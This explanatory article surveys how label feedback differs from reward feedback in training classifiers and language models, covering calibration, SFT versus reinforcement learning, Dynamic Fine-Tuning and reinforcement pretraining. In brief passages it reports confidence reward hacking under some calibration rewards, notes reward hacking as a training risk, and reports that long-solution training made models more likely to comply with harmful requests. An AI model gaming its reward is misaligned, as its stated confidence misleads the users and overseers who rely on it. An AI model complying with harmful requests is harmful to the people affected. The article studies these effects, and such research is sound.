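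Losing the label does less harm when the class of rules H is small, for two reasons. A hundred rules can name at most a hundred different labels for any image, so the learner can ignore at least 9,900 of the 10,000 labels. Also, when only one label is right, a correct guess shows the learner which rules were right and which were wrong in that round. Searching for the right label therefore adds only about |H| to the learner's total regret, and this amount doesn't grow with T. In a general bandit problem, a good outcome for one action gives the learner no information about the others.

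The algorithm that achieves this corrects for what it didn't see by giving more weight to a success the less likely it was to have tried that label, so one lucky guess at an unlikely label can count for a lot. Erez and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the probabilities of the rules from changing too much in response, and this penalty accounts for the |H| in the bound. Their lower bound holds even for i.i.d. data. A class of neural networks usually has far more than 100,000 members, so this result doesn't help with such a class, although a real dataset may be easier than the worst case.

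*Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) proves that with full information, the optimal regret is proportional to √(dT) however many labels there are, even infinitely many. Here d is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can be forced to make with full information when some rule makes no mistakes. With bandit feedback, having infinitely many possible labels makes even a single image too hard, because the learner may never guess the right one.

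If the number of labels, K, is finite, bandit feedback makes learning slower but not impossible. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that, for i.i.d. examples, a learner can learn the same classes from right-or-wrong feedback as from full answers. Its error bounds for bandit feedback contain a factor of K when some rule is perfect, and √K otherwise. The number of guesses a learner needs also depends on the required probability of ending up with a good rule. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) finds that raising this probability adds a fixed number of guesses for some classes and multiplies the number for others. The algorithm behind the older bound takes too much computing time to be practical for very large classes. For random inputs, *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026) analyzes a faster method that relies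 on a routine for finding the best rule on given data. Over T rounds, the method's regret grows as (KT)^(2/3), which is worse than √(KT).

### Why right-or-wrong rewards produce overconfidence

Even a learner with unlimited data loses something if its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that 70 percent of the digits that look like a certain smudge are 4s and the rest are 9s. A classifier that answers 4 with probability p has an expected reward of

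0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

The expected reward is highest at p = 1. Always answering 4 earns 0.70 on average, while answering 4 with probability 0.7, its true frequency, earns only 0.58. The best policy is to always give the most likely label, and it would be the same whether 51 percent or 99 percent of the smudges were 4s. Training on the log loss would have led the classifier to give 4 a probability of 0.7. Its probabilities would then be *calibrated*, meaning that about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right.

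To get calibrated probabilities from a reward, one can make the stated probability part of the action and score it. If the classifier states a probability q that the digit is a 4, its *Brier score* is (q − 1)² when the digit is a 4 and q² when it isn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is minus the score. For the smudge, the expected score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²,

which is lowest at q = 0.7. A scoring rule with this property, that stating the true probability gives the best expected score, is a *proper scoring rule*. The log loss is another. The absolute error |q − outcome| isn't proper, even though it also grows with the distance from the truth. Its expected value here is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. (All this assumes that stating a probability doesn't change the outcome.)

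A small change to the right-or-wrong reward has the same effect. The classifier samples an answer from its probabilities and receives 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that answer. If it gives 4 a probability of 1, answering 4 earns 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 on average, while answering 9 would earn 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, so training shifts probability toward 9. When the probability of 4 reaches 0.7, both answers earn 0 on average and the shift stops. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that training on this reward optimizes the Brier score on average, and recommends it only when the label is unknown. With a known label, one can use the scoring rule directly and avoid sampling noise. *SanSi* (2026) compares this reward with a supervised loss for a model that chooses among set options. Over three runs, the accuracies were within a point of each other, and calibration was slightly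 better with the reward.

### Training language models to state their confidence

Language models that write out their reasoning can't list a probability for every possible answer, but they can give one answer and state their confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

1[right] − (q − 1[right])²,

where q is the stated confidence and 1[right] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One might worry that the model would give absurd answers with zero confidence, since that makes the Brier term perfect. It has no reason to. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². For the smudge, answering 4 with confidence 0.7 earns 0.49, answering 9 with confidence 0.3 earns 0.09, and an absurd answer with confidence 0 earns nothing.

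The log loss is proper, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than the model's best answer. Suppose the log loss replaces the Brier score in the reward, and the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. That answer earns at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0. Giving correctness more weight helps with this question but not with sufficiently hard ones. Damani and colleagues prove that suitable bounded scoring rules avoid the problem.

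They tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They measured *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

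| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on the right-or-wrong reward, the model was right 63 percent of the time and its calibration error was 0.37, the same error it would have if it always reported 100 percent confidence. Its confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, while lowering accuracy by about one point, and roughly halved the calibration error on the other datasets.

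The comparison somewhat favors the new reward, because the researchers asked the other model for its confidence only at test time and never trained it to give one. A fairer comparison is with a second model trained on labels that mark each of the first model's answers as right or wrong. This reduced calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, so most of the improvement was possible without changing the reward, though it required running two large models. *ConfTuner* (2025) also does without a reward, using a form of the Brier score as a fine-tuning loss. Calibration depends on whether the score is proper, and a proper score can serve as either a loss or a reward.

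Such rewards still need care. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies schemes in which the reward for correctness varies with the stated confidence, and reports what it calls confidence reward hacking on practical datasets. Stated confidence in one answer also gives much less information than a full set of probabilities. If a model answers 4 with confidence 0.7, we don't know whether the other 0.3 belongs to 9 or is spread over several digits. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason about the distribution of answers instead of only the most likely one. The Brier term corrects the incentive to overstate confidence, but the feedback is still bandit feedback because it doesn't reveal the right answer when the model is wrong.

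### Giving the label back

A designer who has the labels can avoid these losses. If the action is a list of ten probabilities, one for each digit, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true digit, the reward can even identify the label. For example, if a classifier gives 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 9 and receives ln 0.3, or about −1.2, the digit must have been a 9, as long as no other digit was given exactly 0.3.

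A simpler way is to put the label in the next observation, so that the agent in the classification MDP would receive each new image together with the correct label of the last one. The agent would then get full-information feedback, and each label would again provide 3.32 bits to an agent that starts out knowing nothing. The proof that the best classifier is myopic would still hold, because the label arrives whatever the agent predicted. Hutter's design, which mixes labeled examples with questions, does much the same thing. The loss of information therefore comes from hiding the label inside the reward function, not from the agent-environment interface itself.

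This reply works only if someone knows the label. An advertiser who shows one ad never finds out whether the reader would have clicked on another. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a message routed to one unit of an organization. The outcome shows whether that unit was the right one but, if it wasn't, not which unit would have been. In such cases the information was missing before anyone wrote the task as a reward problem.

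The learner also has to use the label. Hutter's agent does so because it tries to explain everything it observes. Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the policy only in response to rewards, so a label in the observations would help them little unless the policy had a memory and learned to use it. The obvious fix is to train the policy to predict the labels as well, which is supervised learning.

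## How do the parameter updates from labels and from rewards differ?

In a training step on a single image, a label and a right-or-wrong reward change a classifier's parameters in the same direction on average. The average change from the reward equals the change from the label multiplied by the probability that the classifier already gives the right answer. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the average change from the reward is 1,000 times smaller. Researchers who train language models disagree about whether this difference in scale explains why models trained on labels sometimes do badly on new kinds of problems.

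### Two gradients for one classifier

Take a classifier that chooses among three labels. For each image it computes three numbers, its *logits* z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A training step follows the *gradient*, the list of derivatives that shows how fast the objective changes with each logit. Suppose label k is correct. Its probability responds to logit i like this, where 1[i = k] is 1 if i is the correct label and 0 otherwise:

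∂pₖ/∂zᵢ = pₖ(1[i = k] − pᵢ).

Training on a label raises ln pₖ, which is the same as lowering the log loss (cross-entropy). The derivative of ln pₖ is the derivative of pₖ divided by pₖ. This cancels a factor of pₖ and leaves a step of 1[i = k] − pᵢ on logit i. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training raises the expected reward, which is pₖ, so the factor stays and the step is pₖ(1[i = k] − pᵢ).

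Suppose three labels have probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the third is correct. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the step from the label is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), and the expected step from the reward is 0.1 times that, or (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09).

A learner that sees only rewards can't compute the expected step, because it doesn't know which label is correct. It has to estimate the step by sampling an answer a from its policy π, receiving the reward R(a), and moving by R(a) ∇ ln π(a | x), where ∇ stands for the gradient. This is the *policy gradient* method. It is right on average because π ∇ ln π = ∇π:

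E[R(a) ∇ ln π(a | x)] = Σₐ R(a) ∇π(a | x) = ∇E[R(a)].

In the example, the classifier samples the third label one time in ten. When it does, it takes the step (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), the same step it would have taken from the label. The other nine times, the reward is 0 and there is no update.

Most algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the reward so that wrong answers also change the parameters. With a baseline of 0.1, answering 1 gives the step −0.1 × (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) = (−0.03, 0.02, 0.01). This correctly lowers the first logit, but it raises the logit of the second label, which is also wrong, by twice as much as that of the correct third label. The average step over all three answers is still (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09).

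A larger learning rate would make up for the smaller steps on a single image but not on many, because the images share the same parameters and the factor pₖ changes which of them affect the update most. Suppose the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on an easy image and 0.01 on a hard one. The steps on the right label's logit are 0.1 and 0.99 with labels, but 0.09 and about 0.01 with rewards. The hard image therefore contributes most of the update when training on labels, while the easy image contributes most of it when training on rewards.

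The same arithmetic explains why right-or-wrong rewards produce overconfidence. The smudge is a 4 in 70 percent of cases and a 9 otherwise. If the classifier gives 4 a probability of p, the average step on the logit for 4 is 0.7 − p with labels, so p settles at 0.7. With rewards, the average step is 0.4p(1 − p), which stays positive until p reaches 1, so p keeps rising toward 1.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

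A language model is also a policy. It writes a response y to a prompt x one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training of such a model to reproduce given responses, by raising ln π(y\* | x) for a reference response y\*. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite its gradient in three steps:

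∇ ln π(y\* | x) = Σᵧ 1[y = y\*] ∇ ln π(y | x)

= Σᵧ π(y | x) · (1[y = y\*] / π(y | x)) · ∇ ln π(y | x)

= E[(1[y = y\*] / π(y | x)) ∇ ln π(y | x)], with y sampled from π.

The first line is a sum with only one nonzero term. The second multiplies and divides by π(y | x), and the third writes the result as an average over the model's own responses. The last line is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference exactly, multiplied by a weight of 1/π(y | x). In the three-label example, the reference label has probability 0.1, so the weight is 10. On average, one sample in ten matches the label and gives a step ten times as large as the supervised step. The other samples give no step, so the average equals the supervised step.

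The identity proves that SFT and this weighted policy gradient have the same average update, but little else. The rewriting is *importance sampling*, which computes an average under one distribution from samples of another, and it would work for any target responses to which the model gives some probability. SFT doesn't sample responses from the model, so it avoids the rare, enormous steps that a weight of 1/π would cause if it did.

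The gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded even when the reference is unlikely. The 1/π weight cancels against a factor of π in ∇π, and no entry of the resulting step, 1[i = k] − pᵢ, exceeds 1 in size. At this level, Wu and colleagues are wrong that the weight makes gradients excessively large, and *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is wrong to describe gradient explosion. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) accurately states that the correction toward a reference token grows as its probability falls, and that tokens the model already predicts confidently receive small updates.

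The identity also does not determine a unique hidden reward. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive SFT from a different reward, which depends on ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. This reward rises with the probability of a response, whereas the weight in Wu's version falls. They also recommend a different repair, a lower learning rate, because a term that should keep the model close to π₀ drops out of the gradient. In one comparison, the lower rate raised a model's win rate on instruction-following from 15.6 to 21.5 percent, measured after later training on pairs of better and worse responses.

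There is a further gap between the identity and reinforcement learning as people practice it. A math problem may have thousands of correct solutions, and a program that checks the final answer rewards all of them, while 1[y = y\*] rewards one. Let q be the total probability that the model's response is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows ∇q. Dividing by q gives

∇ ln q = ∇q / q,

and this equals the average of ∇ ln π(y | x) over the model's own correct responses. In other words, SFT on correct responses fresh from the model is a policy gradient for the logarithm of its success rate.

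*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends ln q as the objective and treats ordinary reinforcement learning as a first approximation to it. The gradient of ln q is the sum over k of 1/k times the gradient of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the k = 1 term. When q = 0.1, keeping eight terms multiplies the ordinary step by 5.7, and keeping all of them multiplies it by 10. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. *RL2ML* (2026) connects the two objectives with a single adjustable parameter and cautions that the exact logarithm may not be the best choice when samples are limited. These methods add to reinforcement learning much the same kind of weight that Wu and colleagues want to remove from SFT.

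### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues' remedy, *Dynamic Fine-Tuning* (DFT), is a one-line code change that multiplies the loss on each reference token by the model's current probability of that token and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. In the three-label example, this makes the label's step equal to the expected-reward step, without sampling.

The match is also exact for whole responses. Weighting the loss by π(y\* | x) gives π ∇ ln π = ∇π(y\* | x), the gradient of the expected reward when only the reference earns a reward. But this weighting barely trains the model, because the probability of a long response is tiny. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻²³, and the updates are nearly zero. When Wu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, average accuracy on math problems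 went from 15.92 percent before training to 15.75 percent after. Weighting each token's loss separately gave 31.58 percent.

Wu and colleagues adopted the token-by-token version for numerical stability, but it also changes the objective. It increases the sum, over all positions, of the probability the model assigns to the reference's next token given the reference text so far. Unlike an exact-match reward, this objective gives credit for partial matches, so DFT's success is not much evidence for the derivation that led to it.

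Wu and colleagues compared SFT and DFT by training five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT collection. They tested each model on five math benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts per problem. SFT raised average accuracy by 2 to 7 points, depending on the model, and DFT raised it by 3.5 to 16. On the 2024 AIME, a hard competition, the larger Qwen model's accuracy was 6.68 percent before training, 2.48 percent after SFT, and 8.56 percent after DFT.

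Some of this may be because DFT makes the model's probabilities sharper. It pushed more tokens toward very high or very low probabilities, and the least likely tokens were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". The tests sampled answers from the model's own probabilities, so a model that spreads probability over more tokens has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common next token, just as the reward-trained classifier ends up always answering 4 for the smudge.

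### When unlikely tokens are worth learning

Removing the weight of 1/π helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared the log loss with the loss 1 − p, whose gradient is the same as DFT's. They sorted tasks by the average probability the models gave to the reference tokens before fine-tuning, which was about 0.8 for math, 0.5 for medical questions and 0.01 for puzzles that use text in unusual fonts. The loss 1 − p did clearly better on math, the two were about level on medicine, and the log loss did better on the puzzles. At a probability of 0.01, the step on the right logit is 0.99 with the log loss and about 0.01 with 1 − p, so a model trained with 1 − p could hardly begin to learn.

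Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) also found in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that DFT's advantage depends on the task. The table gives average scores in percent from the three groups, except for the Qwen code result, which comes from one benchmark, HumanEval.

| Task and model | Before | SFT | DFT or 1 − p | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 | Wu and colleagues |
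| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| Factual questions | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 | Wu and colleagues |
| Code, LLaMA-2-7B | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 100,000 examples | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Font puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | Li and colleagues |

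DFT does well when the model has already learned most of what it needs and badly when the reference contains something new. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude from the factual questions that weighting by the model's own confidence reinforces its existing predictions. A token's low probability doesn't show whether it is a quirk of one author's wording or a fact the model is supposed to learn.

In one of Li's comparisons, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2 percent on math after training with the ordinary log loss but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2. This was slightly better than the 36.5 percent it scored with 1 − p. Most of the harm on this dataset therefore came from the least likely tokens, and the weighting of the others needed no correction.

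In DFT, a token that gains probability also gains weight, which raises its probability further. Zhu and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. On the 10,000 medical examples, their method, *Anchored SFT*, scored 42.0 percent, well above both SFT and DFT, but it more than doubled the memory needed for training. *PriFT* (2026) finds that DFT drifts further from the pretrained model than SFT does, and takes the weights from a frozen copy of that model instead. Gan and colleagues apply the correction only to tokens below a threshold and add comparisons among eight responses to each prompt. The rankings of these methods are still unsettled. In Gan and colleagues' tests, Anchored SFT beat DFT on five of six math benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but lost on five of six with a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

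Other variants weight tokens or examples differently. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) proposes giving the most weight to tokens that the model hasn't mastered but that aren't hopelessly hard for it. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights whole examples by one minus the model's current success rate, estimated from two attempts, so problems that the model can't solve count most. It keeps the ordinary log loss on every token. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4 percent before training, 52.2 after SFT, 57.4 with this method and 59.4 with reinforcement learning. In a controlled test, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that DFT has a smaller generalization gap than SFT but is limited in how well it can fit very complex data.

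### Does supervised fine-tuning generalize worse?

Many researchers already believed that SFT generalizes less well than reinforcement learning when Wu and colleagues offered the 1/π weight as an explanation. In early 2025, Chu and colleagues had summarized their experiments on card games and navigation as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reports that SFT lowered performance on altered versions of those tasks by 8 to 80 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3 to 61 percent. That paper attributes the difference to the training objective because the pattern remained when the SFT examples contained errors. This doesn't rule out the possibility that better examples would remove the problem.

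Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the comparison on a similar card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sokoban grids with the commands up, down, left and right, then tested it with prompts that renamed the commands, for example as digits. The success rate fell from 98 percent to 0. When they kept the new prompts but scored the answers by the old names, it was 93 percent. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that names the commands, because that part never changed in training.

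The fix was to change the command names from one training example to the next. Lin and colleagues also tried adding written reasoning to the examples:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Original puzzles | Commands renamed as digits | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
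| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

All four SFT rows use the ordinary log loss without correcting for the 1/π weight, so that weight can't explain why the first model failed. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less decisive. The reasoning examples came from another model that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so rewards had already helped to produce the labels. For each model, the researchers also chose the checkpoint with the best average score on these tests. In the card game, SFT with both changes did better than reinforcement learning in most tests, but with five cards instead of four, a Llama model scored 23 percent after SFT and 37 percent after reinforcement learning.

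Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, looked at the kind of data that Wu and colleagues had used. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 math questions, once with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, some of which skip steps, and once with long solutions by a stronger model, keeping only those with correct answers. On a programming benchmark, which neither set covered, the score fell from 37.5 to 20.4 percent with the first set and rose to 55.1 with the second. Training time mattered too. Scores outside math often dipped before recovering, so a test after one pass through the data could make SFT look worse than it was after eight. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing from the same training. (The long solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.)

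DFT still outperforms SFT when both use better data. When Wu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on checked solutions with long reasoning, SFT reached 29.2 percent, up from 18.0 after training on NuminaMath, and DFT reached 38.2. In another test, they trained the model only on correct solutions it had written itself. The log loss gave 24.0 percent and DFT 35.4, compared with 32.0 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. So the form of the loss can matter a good deal even when the data are the same.

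Direct comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning usually change who wrote the responses, how many there are, and what feedback they get, all at once. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently beat SFT at legal translation, and cites similar results in document classification and medical questions. In Zhu and colleagues' medical tests, the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made more difference than the choice between labels and rewards. The reinforcement learning algorithms DAPO and GRPO scored 42.3 and 32.5 percent, and SFT scored 33.4.

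Two groups tried to compare SFT and reinforcement learning on more equal terms. Ren and colleagues gave SFT and GRPO the same model, questions and number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, with mixed results elsewhere. They don't claim a general advantage, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched the amount of data instead. Reinforcement learning samples many responses per question, while SFT often gets only one. When SFT had as many correct responses to learn from, it generalized much better, and when the total number of sampled responses was also equal, it generalized as well as reinforcement learning. It did better still with a careful mix of sources.

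Developers can use both methods, though much of this literature is about choosing between them. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which SFT made later reinforcement learning less effective, and others in which new hybrid methods seemed to beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Some of the hybrid methods' reported gains came from bugs in the training software, and the usual sequence did best once researchers had fixed the bugs.

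## What changes when next-token prediction is trained with rewards?

In ordinary pretraining, a language model is a classifier. It assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text and receives the true one as a label. Developers can also train the same model on the same text with rewards. The model then learns partly from text it wrote itself. If it reasons in writing before it predicts, training shapes that reasoning too.

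### Text generation as an MDP

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, treat a language model as a policy that writes one token at a time. The MDP has these parts:

- The state sₜ is the text so far, meaning the prompt and everything the model has written after it.
- The action aₜ is the next token.
- The next state is sₜ with aₜ appended. Nothing about this step is random.
- The reward r(sₜ, aₜ) is a number for each token, often 0 until the end. The model maximizes the expected sum, with no discount.

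An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Each action becomes part of every later state, whereas in the classification MDP the classifier's answers did not affect which image came next.

Pretraining on human text removes that dependence. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance squared". The model reads as far as "charge" and puts most of its probability on "and". The true token is "size", so the loss is high, but the model still makes its next prediction from the text ending in "charge size". Continuing from the true token, whatever the model predicted, is called *teacher forcing*. The next state depends on the corpus and not on the prediction, so the myopia proof from the classification MDP applies, and the model cannot reduce its loss by choosing predictions that make later tokens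 easier to predict. *Diversity or Precision?* treats each token as a one-step episode to derive the same policy-gradient form of the log loss already derived for SFT.

### Compounding errors

When the model generates text, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Teacher forcing doesn't train it to do this, because human text contains the errors people make rather than the model's. The program that learned to steer by copying a good driver had the same problem when it went off the road.

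Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step, measured in situations that the expert reaches, and each step can cost at most 1. The first disagreement comes at any given step with probability at most ε. In the worst case the learner never recovers, and every step from then on costs 1. Over T steps the extra cost is at most

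ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is no more than T²ε. If each mistake spoiled only itself, the cost would be Tε. For a response of 1,000 tokens and one mistake in 10,000, these come to about 50 spoiled tokens and 0.1. (Roughly one response in ten goes wrong, on average about halfway through.) Doubling the length quadruples the larger figure.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell later showed that the growth is again linear in T if an expert supplies the right action in the states the learner reaches, and if the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited added loss. Reinforcement learning also trains the model in the states it reaches, but it doesn't need an expert to supply the right actions.

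The T² bound is correct but can overstate the loss for language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives two conditions under which it does. First, if only the final answer matters, a ruined response has a loss of 1 however many tokens it contains, so the loss in the example is at most Tε, or 10 percent. Second, the older bound takes ε as given, but ε can shrink as T grows because longer responses provide more training labels (nT for n responses of T tokens).

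For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a finite class Π of policies that includes the expert's, the chance that a whole response departs from the expert's is of the order of

ln(|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. T does not appear. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so Π need not grow with the length either. For experts who vary their choices, as writers do, the error falls more slowly, as 1/√n. The result needs the log loss, and it needs Π to contain a policy that matches the expert, which a finite network trained on everyone's writing can only approximate. So the length of a response isn't by itself a reason to expect imitation to fail.

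### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, kept the corpus in charge of what comes next but let the model reason before each prediction. Their method, RPT, works like this:

1. Take a piece of text from the corpus and cut it off before some token. A small model first screens out positions where the next token is easy to guess.
2. Have the model write eight responses. Each consists of some reasoning and then a prediction.
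3. Give a response a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the true continuation, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model with GRPO, which compares the eight responses with one another.

A prediction may be longer than one token. After "Electric force grows with charge", both "size" and "size and" earn a reward of 1. A prediction that stops in the middle of a token earns 0. Rewarding only the first token, or giving partial credit for wrong guesses, made little difference to the results.

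Training started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, and used the text of 4,428 competition math problems with solutions. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly in 200 held-out samples. Each of the three groups contains only positions above a certain level of uncertainty, and that level rises from one group to the next, so even the "easy" group leaves out the most predictable tokens.

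| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Most of the jump from 3 to 45 percent must come from the model learning to do this unusual task at all. Compared with direct prediction, the gain is 3 to 4 points, which put the model about level with a 32-billion-parameter model that predicts directly. The direct predictors had no further training on competition math, so some of this gain may come from practice on similar text rather than from reasoning.

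RPT also helped on ordinary questions. Accuracy with reasoning rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, and from 36.1 to 39.0 percent on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. On 200 problems with checkable answers, the model's score rose from 51.2 to 56.3 percent, and it remained ahead after further reinforcement learning. Training with the ordinary log loss on the same math text lowered the score to 10.7 percent. That is a weak baseline, though, because the model relied on long reasoning, and this training probably taught it to write like a solution manual instead.

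Getting feedback this way takes a lot of computation. A run of 1,000 steps, with 256 positions per step and eight responses per position, generates about two million responses of up to 8,192 tokens each to score predictions at 256,000 positions. Ordinary pretraining would get that many labels from one pass over roughly two novels' worth of text.

The reward also makes overconfidence a problem again, as it is with other right-or-wrong feedback. This matters for next-token prediction because a text can often continue in several ways.

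### Rewarding the gain in probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid this by rewarding reasoning for how much it improves the model's probabilities. The model reads a text up to a random position and writes a thought c. It then gives a probability to the true next token x, and a slowly updated copy of the model, p̄, does the same without the thought. The reward is

r(c) = ln p(x | text, c) − ln p̄(x | text).

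If the thought raises the probability of the true token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5 = 0.92, and if it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is ln 0.5 = −0.69. In one example, a news story about a school ornament competition stops at "The four winning classes will", and the model's thought is that the next words probably give a detail such as what the classes receive.

The average reward over the true next tokens equals how much the thought reduces log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so overconfidence lowers the average reward. Suppose a text continues with "the" 70 percent of the time and "a" otherwise, and without thinking the model gives each a probability of 0.5. A thought that raises the probability of "the" to 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.08. One that raises it to 0.99 gets −0.70, because the log loss is so large when the next word is "a". RPT's reward would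 favor the second thought.

RLP samples 16 thoughts at each position and compares each thought's reward with the group's average. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with four thoughts that all hurt the prediction, with rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. The thought with a reward of −0.30 is above the average of −0.55, so training makes it more likely. They correctly argue that moving probability from worse thoughts to less bad ones still raises the expected reward.

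The copy's score, ln p̄, is the same for all 16 thoughts at a position, so subtracting the group average cancels it. By Hatamizadeh and colleagues' formulas, rewarding the plain log-probability would therefore produce exactly the same update. They credit the copy with stabilizing training and discouraging reward hacking, and tested four speeds of updating it, which gave average scores between 38.8 and 39.5. If the term cancels, that spread is a rough measure of the noise between runs.

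A small Qwen model and a larger Nemotron model were trained, then tested on math and science questions before and after an identical round of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Model and pretraining | Average score | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, as released | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Same, plus 1 billion tokens with the log loss | 30.9 | 39.9 |
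| Same, plus 1 billion tokens with RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, 20 trillion tokens with the log loss | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Same, 19.8 trillion tokens, then 250 million with RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

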